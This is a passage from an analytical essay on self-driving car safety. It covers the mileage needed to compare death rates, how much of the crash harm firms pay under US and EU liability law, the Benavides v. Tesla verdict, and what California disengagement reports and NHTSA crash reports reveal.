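They first asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If deaths occur at a rate *λ* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is *e<sup>−λn</sup>*. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% at the human rate, which gives

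*n = 3.0/λ*

A fleet that does have accidents needs a different calculation. The margin of error on a rate shrinks with the square root of the number of events, and it takes about 96 of them to know the rate to within 20%. The distance is then

*n = 96/λ*

The table shows the results for the American rates that Kalra and Paddock used.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no event needed to match humans | Miles needed to know a human-level rate within 20% |
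|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

When RAND published these figures, they seemed to rule out proving safety by road testing. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's cars have now driven 200 million miles without a driver, which is more than the distances for injuries and crashes in the last column.

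These miles are still far too few to compare death rates. Human drivers would have had about two deaths over that distance, a number so small that luck could easily make a dangerous fleet look safe, or the reverse. Waymo also can't use the calculation that assumes no deaths, because people have died in crashes that involved its cars, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding human driver hit a line of stopped vehicles. A single death, whoever was at fault, raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

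A safer car's injury rate is also harder to measure precisely, because there are fewer injuries to count. If a fleet had 80% fewer injuries per mile than human drivers, it would have to drive about 625 million miles before anyone knew its injury rate to within 20%. Showing that the fleet was safer than human drivers would be much easier. Over 200 million miles it would have about 31 injuries, compared with 154 at the human rate, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance. The comparison would still have to account for the kinds of road the fleet uses and for the many minor human crashes that nobody reports.

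None of this gives a company a reason to want crashes. Miles without a crash are also evidence, and the kind a company hopes for. But simulation cannot replace real crashes for checking the simulator itself. If a simulator predicts 30 injuries per 100 million miles and 60 occur on the road, engineers know the simulator is wrong and can compare real crashes with simulated ones to find out why. The more a company relies on simulated crashes for training, the more it needs this check. Minor collisions can provide most of it, since they are far more common than serious ones and much cheaper.

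Larger fleets will shorten the wait. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's fleet at about 2,000 cars, each covering about 1,000 miles a week. Claims Journal reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000. At the same weekly mileage, those cars would reach 8.8 billion miles in a little over eight years. Waymo would replace the software many times before then, so once it knew its death rate to within 20%, the figure would be an average over versions it had mostly stopped using.

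## How much of the harm the firm pays for

If a crash recording adds little to what a firm can learn from near misses and simulation, it can noticeably affect how careful the firm is only where the firm's losses from a crash are also small. One of those losses is compensation, which depends on *s*, the share of the harm that the firm pays for. The table uses the earlier example, in which a crash does $5 million of harm, costs the firm $1 million in reputation and permits, and provides a lesson worth $0.5 million to the firm. The last column compares the firm's crashes with the number it would have if the lesson were worth nothing.

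| Share of harm the firm pays for | Stake if the data were worthless | Stake with the data | Extra crashes due to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6.0m | $5.5m | 9% |
| 60% | $4.0m | $3.5m | 14% |
| 33% | $2.65m | $2.15m | 23% |
| 10% | $1.5m | $1.0m | 50% |
| 0% | $1.0m | $0.5m | 100% |

Nobody seems to have measured *s* for self-driving companies, and most claims are resolved privately. The limited evidence suggests that *s* is low for driver-assistance systems and much higher for driverless taxis, at least when the taxi was at fault.

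### Who gets the blame

The maker of a driver-assistance system can usually blame the customer. Tesla's owner's manual says the driver must stay in control whether or not Autopilot is on, and Tesla relies on this in court. Before losing a case in Miami in 2025, Tesla had won two trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases, as Thadani and Siddiqui recount in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*.

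Sometimes the driver is plainly to blame. In Texas, a Tesla driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. But if a better warning or an automatic limit would have prevented a crash, it would have prevented all of the harm, whoever was mostly at fault.

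A driverless taxi company has no customer at the wheel. It wrote the software, runs the car and is responsible for the remote assistants, so it can only blame someone outside the car. *s* is probably high when a robotaxi runs a red light, but it may be close to zero when the robotaxi fails to avoid another driver who runs one, a gap Wansley wants to close. The company sometimes pays even when another driver is at fault, as Cruise did in San Francisco.

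### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

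Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, arguing that it should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and done more to make sure drivers paid attention, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

In August 2025 a federal jury put the losses at $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, making Tesla's share $42.6 million. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay the rest, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025), though he had settled separately with the victims. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

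Tesla could have paid much less, but it refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported. The offer was 47% of the losses the jury later found. Tesla presumably expected a trial to cost it less than $60 million on average, and it may also have worried that a large settlement would encourage more lawsuits.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled yet. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama, the states this federal appeals court covers, asked it to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages Tesla owes, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A Florida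 bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can file it again.

What Tesla ends up paying for this crash depends heavily on the appeal.

| Result of the appeal | Tesla pays | Share of the $129m in losses |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $242.6m | 188% |
| Punitive damages fall to three times Tesla's compensatory part | $170.4m | 132% |
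| Punitive damages disappear | $42.6m | 33% |
| Tesla wins outright | $0 | 0% |

Few plaintiffs reach a verdict. Electrek (2026) counts at least four more Autopilot suits that Tesla has settled since the verdict. Averaged over all Autopilot crashes, including those in which nobody sues, *s* is almost certainly far below 188% and may well be below 33%.

### When the firm holds the evidence

A victim normally has to prove that the software was defective, and the best proof may be the same recording the company can train on. In the Key Largo case, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" of video and other data to Tesla's servers within about three minutes, according to Electrek (2025). The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy on the servers too.

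For years Tesla said it did not have the data. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker, who found the snapshot within minutes. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. The video showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, a distance the car would cover in 1.3 seconds at 62 mph. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

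Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied that it had hidden anything. Judge Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving it. Someone familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably influenced the verdict a good deal. In a separate case in October 2025, a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla for repeatedly failing to produce documents about vehicle testing, as Bolado (2025) reported in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*.

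Tesla received the snapshot of the Benavides crash within minutes, but the victims needed more than five years and a specialist to get it. When plaintiffs drop a claim or settle for little because they lack such evidence, *s* falls, but the company can still learn from the crash. Nothing in the Benavides case shows that Tesla trained its software on the snapshot.

### Settlements, arbitration and insurance

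Trials are slow and risky, so victims often accept less than they have lost. Suppose a victim has lost $10 million, has a 40% chance of winning all of it, and would spend $1 million on a trial. Going to court is worth $3 million on average, so the victim may do better by accepting an offer of $3.5 million, in which case the company pays 35% of the harm. Settlements can also keep the causes of a crash out of public view. Benavides's sister and Angulo said they had turned down a confidential settlement from Tesla for "a lot of money" because they wanted the public to know how the company had behaved.

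Arbitration clauses send a dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. They generally bind only people who agreed to them, so they can cover car buyers and taxi passengers but not pedestrians. Arbitrators sometimes rule against the company. In June 2025, one ordered Tesla to refund a customer the $10,600 he had paid for Full Self-Driving software he never got to use. But a refund of that size does little to deter a company, and the case did not involve an injury.

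Insurance does not weaken a firm's financial incentive to prevent accidents if the premium rises whenever the firm takes less care. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, expects premiums for self-driving cars to work this way, because insurers will be able to see how far the cars travel and how risky each mile is. That seems right for a fleet with a long record, but it is less convincing for a new software release, whose risk depends on testing that insurers may not see. If the premium per mile is the same whether or not the firm tests the release for another month, the extra testing saves the firm nothing on insurance.

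When a customer owns the car, the customer's insurer often pays the victim. The insurer may then be able to claim the money back from the manufacturer, but after a minor crash, proving a software defect would probably cost more than the claim is worth.

### Firms that cannot pay

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay for the harm it might do. If an uninsured start-up has $1 million left and its car does $5 million of harm, *s* is at most 20%. A crash that did $50 million of harm would cost it the same $1 million, so the start-up has no more financial reason to avoid the worse crash, and raising the damages wouldn't change that.

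Alphabet and Tesla could pay almost any plausible damages award, so the problem mainly concerns smaller developers. It can also arise inside a rich group, because a parent company can put its self-driving unit in a subsidiary, whose debts the parent does not normally have to pay.

A government can require developers to buy insurance before they drive on public roads. The developer then pays for the expected harm in advance, while it still has money. This restores its reason to take care only if the premium depends on how careful it is, and a policy that covers $5 million doesn't cover harm beyond that amount. A fund for the victims of bankrupt companies deters less, because it compensates the victims without increasing what the company itself stands to lose. If the industry finances the fund, careful companies also pay for the harm that careless ones cause.

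### What American law requires

American product liability is mostly state law. Lawyers often call it strict, but as Shavell notes, a victim must show that the product was defective, not just that it caused the harm.

Florida's courts use two tests for a defect: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Under both, they judge the product by the state of the art when the company made it, not when the injury happened.

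*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, argues that the Model S passes both tests. According to the brief, no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and a car that braked for objects outside its lane would also have braked for imaginary ones and risked being hit from behind. The jury had to weigh that trade-off and sided with the plaintiffs.

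The state-of-the-art rule makes it legally safer for a company to learn, because a lesson from a later crash does not make its older cars defective. The rule fits software less well, since a company can update a car years after building it. The date of manufacture is therefore a poor guide to what the company could have fixed before a crash.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) addresses that problem. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies first sell or put into service from 9 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that start date, which is one day earlier than in the original text. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later update or other change substantially modifies them, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

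The directive closes several of the gaps that kept Tesla's share low in Florida.

| What can lower the firm's share | In Florida | Under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else was also at fault | Tesla owed 33% of the victims' losses | The firm owes the victim everything, though national law may let it recover part from the other person |
| The firm holds the evidence | The plaintiffs needed years to get it | If the firm does not disclose evidence that it has to disclose, the court presumes a defect |
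| The software can change after the sale | The court applies the state of the art at manufacture | The firm is liable for faulty updates, and for missing safety updates, while it controls the software |
| The customer signed a contract | An arbitration clause can keep the claim out of court | No contract can limit or exclude the firm's liability to the victim |

Under the European rule, Tesla would have owed the Key Largo victims all of their compensatory damages, because McGee was a third party. If McGee had been hurt, a court could have reduced his compensation because of his carelessness. A manufacturer can therefore still reduce what it owes by blaming a supervising driver, but only when that driver is the one seeking compensation.

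Robotaxi companies cannot avoid the directive by never selling a car, because a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult for a victim to prove, and a defect is likely, the court presumes one unless the company disproves it.

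The directive still requires the product to be defective, so liability is not fully strict. It also excludes some of the harms that companies already find easiest to ignore. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work. If a robotaxi ran over a fire department's hose, the department would have to rely on other national law.

Another exception is that a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. Wholly new kinds of failure are the most likely to qualify, and recordings of them are also the most valuable, so *s* could be zero when *V* is highest. The exception should be hard to use, though. It depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a company should not qualify merely because it did not look for the defect.

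### Paying damages to the state

Shavell shows that making every company pay its victims in full doesn't solve the problem when two self-driving cars collide. Suppose A and B each own one of the cars and each lose $25,000. The accident costs society $50,000, but under ordinary strict liability each pays for the other's loss, so each bears only half the total.

| Rule | A's own loss | A receives | A pays | A bears |
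|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | $0 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the other person | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the state | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

In one of Shavell's examples, a buyer can spend an extra $1,000 on a safer car and prevent 0.025 accidents on average, which saves society $1,250. Under ordinary strict liability, the buyer saves only $625, so they choose the cheaper car. Making the manufacturers liable to the victims gives the same result, because each manufacturer passes its $25,000 liability on to its customer as a charge per mile. If the payments go to the state instead, the buyer bears the full $50,000 per accident and pays for the extra safety.

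Like ordinary strict liability, the rule encourages precautions that no court could observe. But victims would receive no damages, so they would rely on their own insurance.

Shavell recognises that the rule gives people a reason to conceal accidents, since A and B could save $50,000 between them by keeping quiet. He thinks this will be manageable because self-driving cars will record their movements electronically and the state can require reports. Cruise's incomplete reports and the years of argument over Tesla's snapshot suggest that the state would need to get the records directly from the cars rather than from the company.

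The proposal also adds little when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian suffers nearly all of the harm, so a company strictly liable to them already pays for nearly all of it. Shavell thinks paying the state may have only a modest advantage in such accidents. The proposal would also be hard on pedestrians with no insurance.

Full liability can also make the firm too careful. In the worked example, raising *s* to 100% gives the firm a stake of $5.5 million, against society's $4.5 million, because the firm loses $1 million in reputation and permits on top of the damages. Crashes would be 18% below the best rate, and the firm would spend more on the extra safety than it was worth.

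### Punishing a firm that knew the risk

Punitive damages can make up for crashes that a company never pays for. If it pays after only one crash in four, paying four times the harm in that one makes its average cost equal the average harm. By this reasoning, the Miami verdict, at 1.88 times the losses, would be about right if Tesla paid in 53% of comparable crashes. With the reduction the three states want, Tesla would have to pay in 76% of them. Both figures look high given Tesla's earlier record of trial victories and settlements, so the award may not be excessive as a deterrent, unless damage to Tesla's reputation makes up the difference.

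However, courts normally base punitive damages on how badly the defendant behaved, rather than setting them this way. In Florida product cases, the conduct must be equivalent to criminal manslaughter, and even gross negligence is not enough, according to the law firm Maderal Byrne (2026). In 2023 a Florida judge found "reasonable evidence" that Elon Musk and other Tesla managers knew Autopilot was defective (Insurance Journal, *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect*, 2023). An appeals court later rejected the claim for punitive damages in that case.

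Before the Miami trial, Judge Bloom wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life for the sake of developing their product" (Fortune, 2025). She was deciding only what the jury could consider, and her remark was about product development in general, not crash recordings. It would also describe a company that tolerated crashes for their data.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla deserved no punishment because it did nothing reprehensible, and notes that the jury held McGee mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that awards of this size will lead companies to abandon new safety features. This resembles the argument that liability makes firms deploy too little. It is somewhat persuasive for features that save many lives, but less so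 for Autopilot's limits on where and how drivers could use it, because better limits would themselves have been a safety feature.

A rule that punishes a company only for trade-offs it makes knowingly can also discourage it from studying the risks. An engineer's memo estimating how many crashes another month of testing would prevent is useful for deciding when to release the software. But the memo is also evidence that the company knew the risk, so managers who fear punitive damages may prefer that nobody write it.

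### Charging the firm for its data

A court could try to cancel the value of the data by adding it to the damages. In the care model, suppose the firm pays damages *D* after a crash. Its stake equals society's when

*D + R − V = H − W*

so the right amount is

*D = H − R + (V − W)*

The correct adjustment is *V − W*, the firm's gain from the data minus society's, because adding all of *V* would ignore society's gain. For an accident that causes $5 million of harm and a $1 million loss of reputation and permits, the correct damages are as follows.

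| Who gains from the lesson | *V* | *W* | Right damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm and society gain equally | $0.5m | $0.5m | $4.0m |
| The firm gains more than society | $1.0m | $0.5m | $4.5m |
| Society gains more than the firm | $0.5m | $1.5m | $3.0m |

The firm in the example already pays $3 million in damages. If the firm and society gain equally from the accident data, the damages should rise by $1 million, but only because the firm currently pays for too little of the harm. If society gains more than the firm, the damages should stay at $3 million.

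No court could work out *V* and *W* with much confidence. It would have to estimate how likely the company was to learn the same lesson from a near miss or a simulation, and *V* is very sensitive to that chance. The court would also have to separate real improvements from customers taken from rivals, and to predict what other companies would eventually learn. The company owns most of the relevant evidence and would have an incentive to say that the recording was worthless.

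A charge that depended on what the company had learned could also discourage learning. Suppose that analysing a crash costs $100,000 and would produce a lesson worth $600,000 to the company and $2 million to everyone together. A company that had to hand over the $600,000 would lose $100,000 by doing the analysis, so it would not do it. The European directive avoids a similar disincentive to fix software by providing that a product is not defective merely because the company later released a better version or an update.

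A fixed charge per crash would preserve the reason to learn, because the company would owe the same amount whether or not it studied the recording. But the charge would be too high for the tenth crash of a familiar kind and too low for the first crash of a new kind. Raising *s* is more practical, because courts already have to measure the harm.

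## What disengagement and crash reports reveal

Courts, customers and insurers can penalize a company only for failures they know about. To judge whether a company tolerated a failure, an outsider also needs to know when the company found out, how often the failure happened afterwards, and whether an earlier fix was possible. For years, people outside the industry relied mainly on two public records, the disengagement reports companies filed in California and the crash reports they file with NHTSA. California abolished its disengagement reports in 2026.

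### What counted as a disengagement

From 2014, any company testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report to the DMV each year how far its cars had driven and when they had disengaged. This requirement applied to tests with and without a human driver, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). It did not cover simulation, private roads, other states, or driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot.

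The disengagement reporting requirement also did not cover driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers, so Waymo never had to report disengagements in its paid service. All the companies together reported just over 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

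Under the old rule, a disengagement happened when autonomous mode shut off because of a detected failure, or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. Each company had to decide for itself what safe operation required, and their standards differed.

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, said in its 2015 filing that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times, nearly always for routine reasons. It reported only 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. In 272 of them, the technology had detected a failure. In the other 69, the driver took over, and Google judged this necessary for safety after simulating what the car would have done otherwise. The car hit something in 13 of those simulations.

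Apple at first counted nearly every takeover as a disengagement, but in mid-2018 it began to count only those it considered important. Its filing for that year listed 69,510 disengagements in about 80,000 miles, but only 28 came from the 56,000 miles it drove after the change. The average distance between reported disengagements rose from about a third of a mile to about 2,000 miles. Apple's software cannot have improved 6,000-fold in a few months, so nearly all of the increase must have come from the new definition.

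Even the California DMV has described the rule in different ways. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old reports as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is much broader than the definition companies were using.

### What researchers found in the filings

The filings were more useful for studying causes than for comparing companies. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) examined 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents from about 1.1 million miles of testing in California. It traced 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning system, which had decided wrongly or too late. There was one accident for every 127 disengagements, but that ratio depends on how readily each company's drivers took over.

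Favarò, Eurich and Nader had to piece together trends from fragmented records, and they blamed part of the difficulty on the regulations (*Autonomous Vehicles' Disengagements*, 2018). Dixit, Chand and Nair found that test drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to take control (*Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, 2016). At 30 mph, a car covers about 37 feet in that time. The drivers reacted more slowly as the cars covered more miles, perhaps because they had come to trust the cars.

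Journalists used the same filings to rank companies, although the DMV says it did not design them for that. In the 2019 ranking, the Chinese company Baidu came first with 18,050 miles per disengagement, up from about 206 a year earlier. Waymo averaged 13,219. But Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles and reported six disengagements, so three more would have put it behind Waymo.

### Two firms with the same software

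Suppose two firms test identical software for 100,000 miles each, and the software makes 20 dangerous mistakes in each fleet. Firm A tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble. They take over for all 20 mistakes and another 180 times as a precaution. Firm B tells its drivers to let the car continue unless a crash looks imminent. They take over for 10 of the mistakes and leave the car to handle the other 10.

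Suppose also that a fault has a 1% chance of ending in a crash if the driver takes over early, 5% if the driver takes over late, and 10% if nobody takes over.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Software faults | 20 | 20 |
| Takeovers at a fault | 20 | 10 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 180 | 0 |
| Disengagements reported | 200 | 10 |
| Miles per disengagement | 500 | 10,000 |
| Expected crashes | 0.2 | 1.5 |

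Firm B looks 20 times better than Firm A but should expect 7.5 times as many crashes. Firm A could improve its figure by leaving out the precautionary takeovers, as the definition arguably allowed, so firms ranked lower for reporting candidly as well as for being cautious.

The temptation grows with the value of a good ranking. If Firm A copied Firm B's instructions, it would expect 1.3 more crashes. At $3.5 million per crash, the figure from the earlier worked example, those would cost it about $4.6 million. If a better ranking improved the terms of its next funding round by more than that, Firm A would gain by telling its drivers to wait. Most crashes in testing do much less harm than the example assumes, so a better ranking would usually cost less.

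Firm B also records how each fault plays out on the road, while Firm A has to simulate the outcome. A firm that let faults continue because it wanted the recordings would therefore have looked safer in California's reports than one that stopped them early.

Some companies objected to the rankings. Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt argued in his 2020 blog post *The Disengagement Myth* that many takeovers come from caution or courtesy to other drivers rather than errors by the car. Vogt had an interest in saying so, but the table supports his argument.

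### What California requires now

The California DMV finalised new rules on 28 April 2026. It accepted the industry's argument that disengagements often have routine causes and are less informative about safety than other events. Companies now report their mileage every month, along with the events in the table below, which comes from the adopted rules.

| Event | When a company must report it | What it can miss |
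|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the software from driving reliably | A malfunction that no driver reacts to |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | A car that blocks the road but later moves off by itself |
| Hard braking | A test car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by 3 m/s or more, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher | A car that should have braked and didn't |
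| Crash | The crash meets the federal reporting thresholds | A near miss |
| Police notice | An officer issues a notice for a traffic violation | A violation that no officer sees |

The new reports on failures, immobilisations, braking and mileage became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect on the day the DMV finalised them, the reports became compulsory on 26 August, and only two full months of them were due by early December. It is too soon to see trends in them.

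The new count of system failures corrects most of the distortion in the worked example. Firm A would report 20 failures and Firm B only 10, because Firm B's drivers did not respond to the rest, so Firm B would still look twice as good. Companies must also decide what counts as a malfunction, and software that runs normally but predicts badly, as Waymo's did near school buses, might not qualify. But a company can no longer leave out a failure because a simulation suggests it would have ended harmlessly, which limits the kind of filtering Google used in 2015.

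During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company waited 53 minutes on hold. Before the new rules required immobilisation reports, the DMV learned of such incidents from social media and the news. But the California State Assembly's paper also says the cars eventually completed their trips, so many of those stops might not count as immobilisations under the new definition, and the reports may leave them out.

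Hard braking is the closest thing to a near miss that companies now have to report. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022. The driver behind usually gets the blame, even if the self-driving car braked for no good reason, so a company may pay very little when its car brakes needlessly and is hit. Cruise recalled software over this kind of braking after NHTSA opened an investigation. A run of hard-braking reports could show the DMV a similar pattern before anyone is hurt, but companies have to report hard braking only during tests, not on paid robotaxi rides.

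The DMV's power to demand evidence may matter more than the monthly counts. The DMV can now ask for sensor data and camera footage from the 30 seconds before a collision or a system failure, and it can suspend the permit of a company that does not respond. Companies must keep collision data for three years. In 2023 the DMV had to learn from another agency that Cruise's account of a crash was incomplete.

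Under its new rules, the DMV can also respond to a failure without stopping a company altogether, by limiting its fleet size, location, speed or the weather it operates in (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Under the old rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it had taken action against just two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after a series of incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). A penalty that a regulator is willing to use can raise *R*, a company's average loss of reputation and permits per crash, more than a ruinous one it almost never uses.

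### The federal crash reporting order

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes since 2021. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to the companies it names, of which there were 106 in May 2026. The order sets different reporting thresholds for systems that do all the driving and for driver assistance, which a human has to supervise.

| Most serious result of the crash | Self-driving system | Driver assistance |
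|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Within five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less | By the 15th of the next month, if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

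For reporting purposes, a crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Without that window, a company could avoid a report whenever its software switched itself off just before impact. In October 2021, for example, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds after its self-driving system shut down.

The 2025 amendment took effect on 16 June and reduced the paperwork. NHTSA ended the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes, the monthly statements from companies with nothing to report, and most reports of minor bumps in which another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi. It expects companies to spend about 19,200 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,300. Crash counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable, because a company's total could fall without its cars becoming safer.

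NHTSA's crash-reporting order runs until April 2028. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), the agency kept the order unchanged and asked the White House budget office to renew its approval for collecting the reports. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Commenters had asked it to add near misses, fleet mileage and independent checks of what companies report. NHTSA refused, mostly because of the burden, and said it had not designed the order for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

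The missing mileage makes it hard to tell whether a company has dealt with a failure. Suppose a company reports 10 crashes of one kind this year and 10 the next. The crash rate halved if its fleet drove twice as far in the second year, but stayed the same if the fleet drove the same distance. California's monthly mileage reports will help distinguish the two cases there, but a company can have most of its crashes in other states.

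The order gives companies a strong reason to report. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA also checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies have left out. Those checks work for a collision that damages a car or injures someone, but they work badly for a near miss, where the company may have the only recording.

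### What companies may keep confidential

A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a crash report from the public: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions its maker designed it for, and the written narrative. It has to mark the exact text and justify the request, and NHTSA can refuse.

An outsider would most need three parts of a crash report to judge whether a company tolerated a failure. The software version shows whether the same software kept failing. The operating conditions show whether the company put its cars where they were not ready to drive. The narrative can show whether this was a new kind of crash or one that had happened many times before. With all three missing, the public can still see when and where the car crashed and how bad the damage was, but can seldom work out why.

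Companies have legitimate reasons to ask for crash narratives to be redacted. A narrative could identify someone who was hurt, or help a rival work out how the system makes decisions. But the same redaction would protect a company that had ignored a warning, and the public cannot tell from a redacted report which kind of information was removed.

### Tesla and Waymo

Tesla has withheld the narratives of some of its robotaxi crashes, but at least some of its recent filings contain useful detail. In one, a remote operator in Houston steered a stopped car onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. It was the first crash in which Tesla listed a remote operator as the driver, though two earlier ones had also involved remote control. With such details, an outsider could look for a pattern in Tesla's remote driving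 that redacted narratives would have hidden.

Tesla also publishes its own crash statistics for Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance system it sells to car owners. In June two US senators asked NHTSA to examine these statistics, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). The federal reports are a poor check on them because they leave out minor driver-assistance crashes and don't include miles driven.

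Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city, compares its crash rates with estimates for human drivers, and lets anyone download the crash data behind the comparison. It also generally leaves its crash narratives public. Waymo is therefore much easier to check than Tesla, but it still chooses what to publish. Its disclosures count crashes, so they can miss repeated failures that don't cause one, such as driving past stopped school buses.

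Even with Waymo's data, people disagree about how safe its cars are. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, considers Waymo's record promising but narrow (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). But according to Walford, researchers at Hunter College in New York found that Waymo's cars have crashes involving death or serious injury at 1.5 times the rate of New York City's for-hire drivers, and at more than three times that rate in the San Francisco Bay Area.

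Part of the disagreement probably comes from which human drivers are used for comparison. For-hire drivers in New York are professionals in slow traffic, and a comparison with ordinary drivers on similar roads could come out differently. The number of serious crashes is also tiny. The California State Assembly's paper counts seven crashes with serious injuries and two deaths in federal reports from the whole industry since 2021. Seven events are so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 200% of the observed rate. The reports also include crashes that somebody else caused.

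### Settlements that hide the cause

A company can also keep a failure quiet by paying the victim not to discuss it. *Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) models a firm that sells a product in two periods. Injuries in the first period show the firm how safe the product is, and it can then keep the design or pay to develop a safer one. If the firm settles lawsuits publicly, customers also learn about the injuries, and a firm with an unsafe product loses sales unless it improves the design. If it settles confidentially, it can keep selling the unsafe design. Average safety is therefore lower with confidential settlements and can decline over time.

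In an invented example, a robotaxi firm discovers, after a year on the road, a flaw that will cause 10 crashes next year. Each crash will do $5 million of harm, of which the firm pays 60%. A $30 million redesign would prevent eight of the crashes and $40 million of harm, so it is worth its cost to society. If riders knew about the flaw and the firm did nothing, the firm would lose $15 million in fares.

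| How the firm settles | Damages it avoids by redesigning | Fares it keeps by redesigning | Total gain | Does it redesign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In public | $24m | $15m | $39m | Yes |
| In secret | $24m | $0 | $24m | No |
| In secret, and later victims recover only 40% | $16m | $0 | $16m | No |

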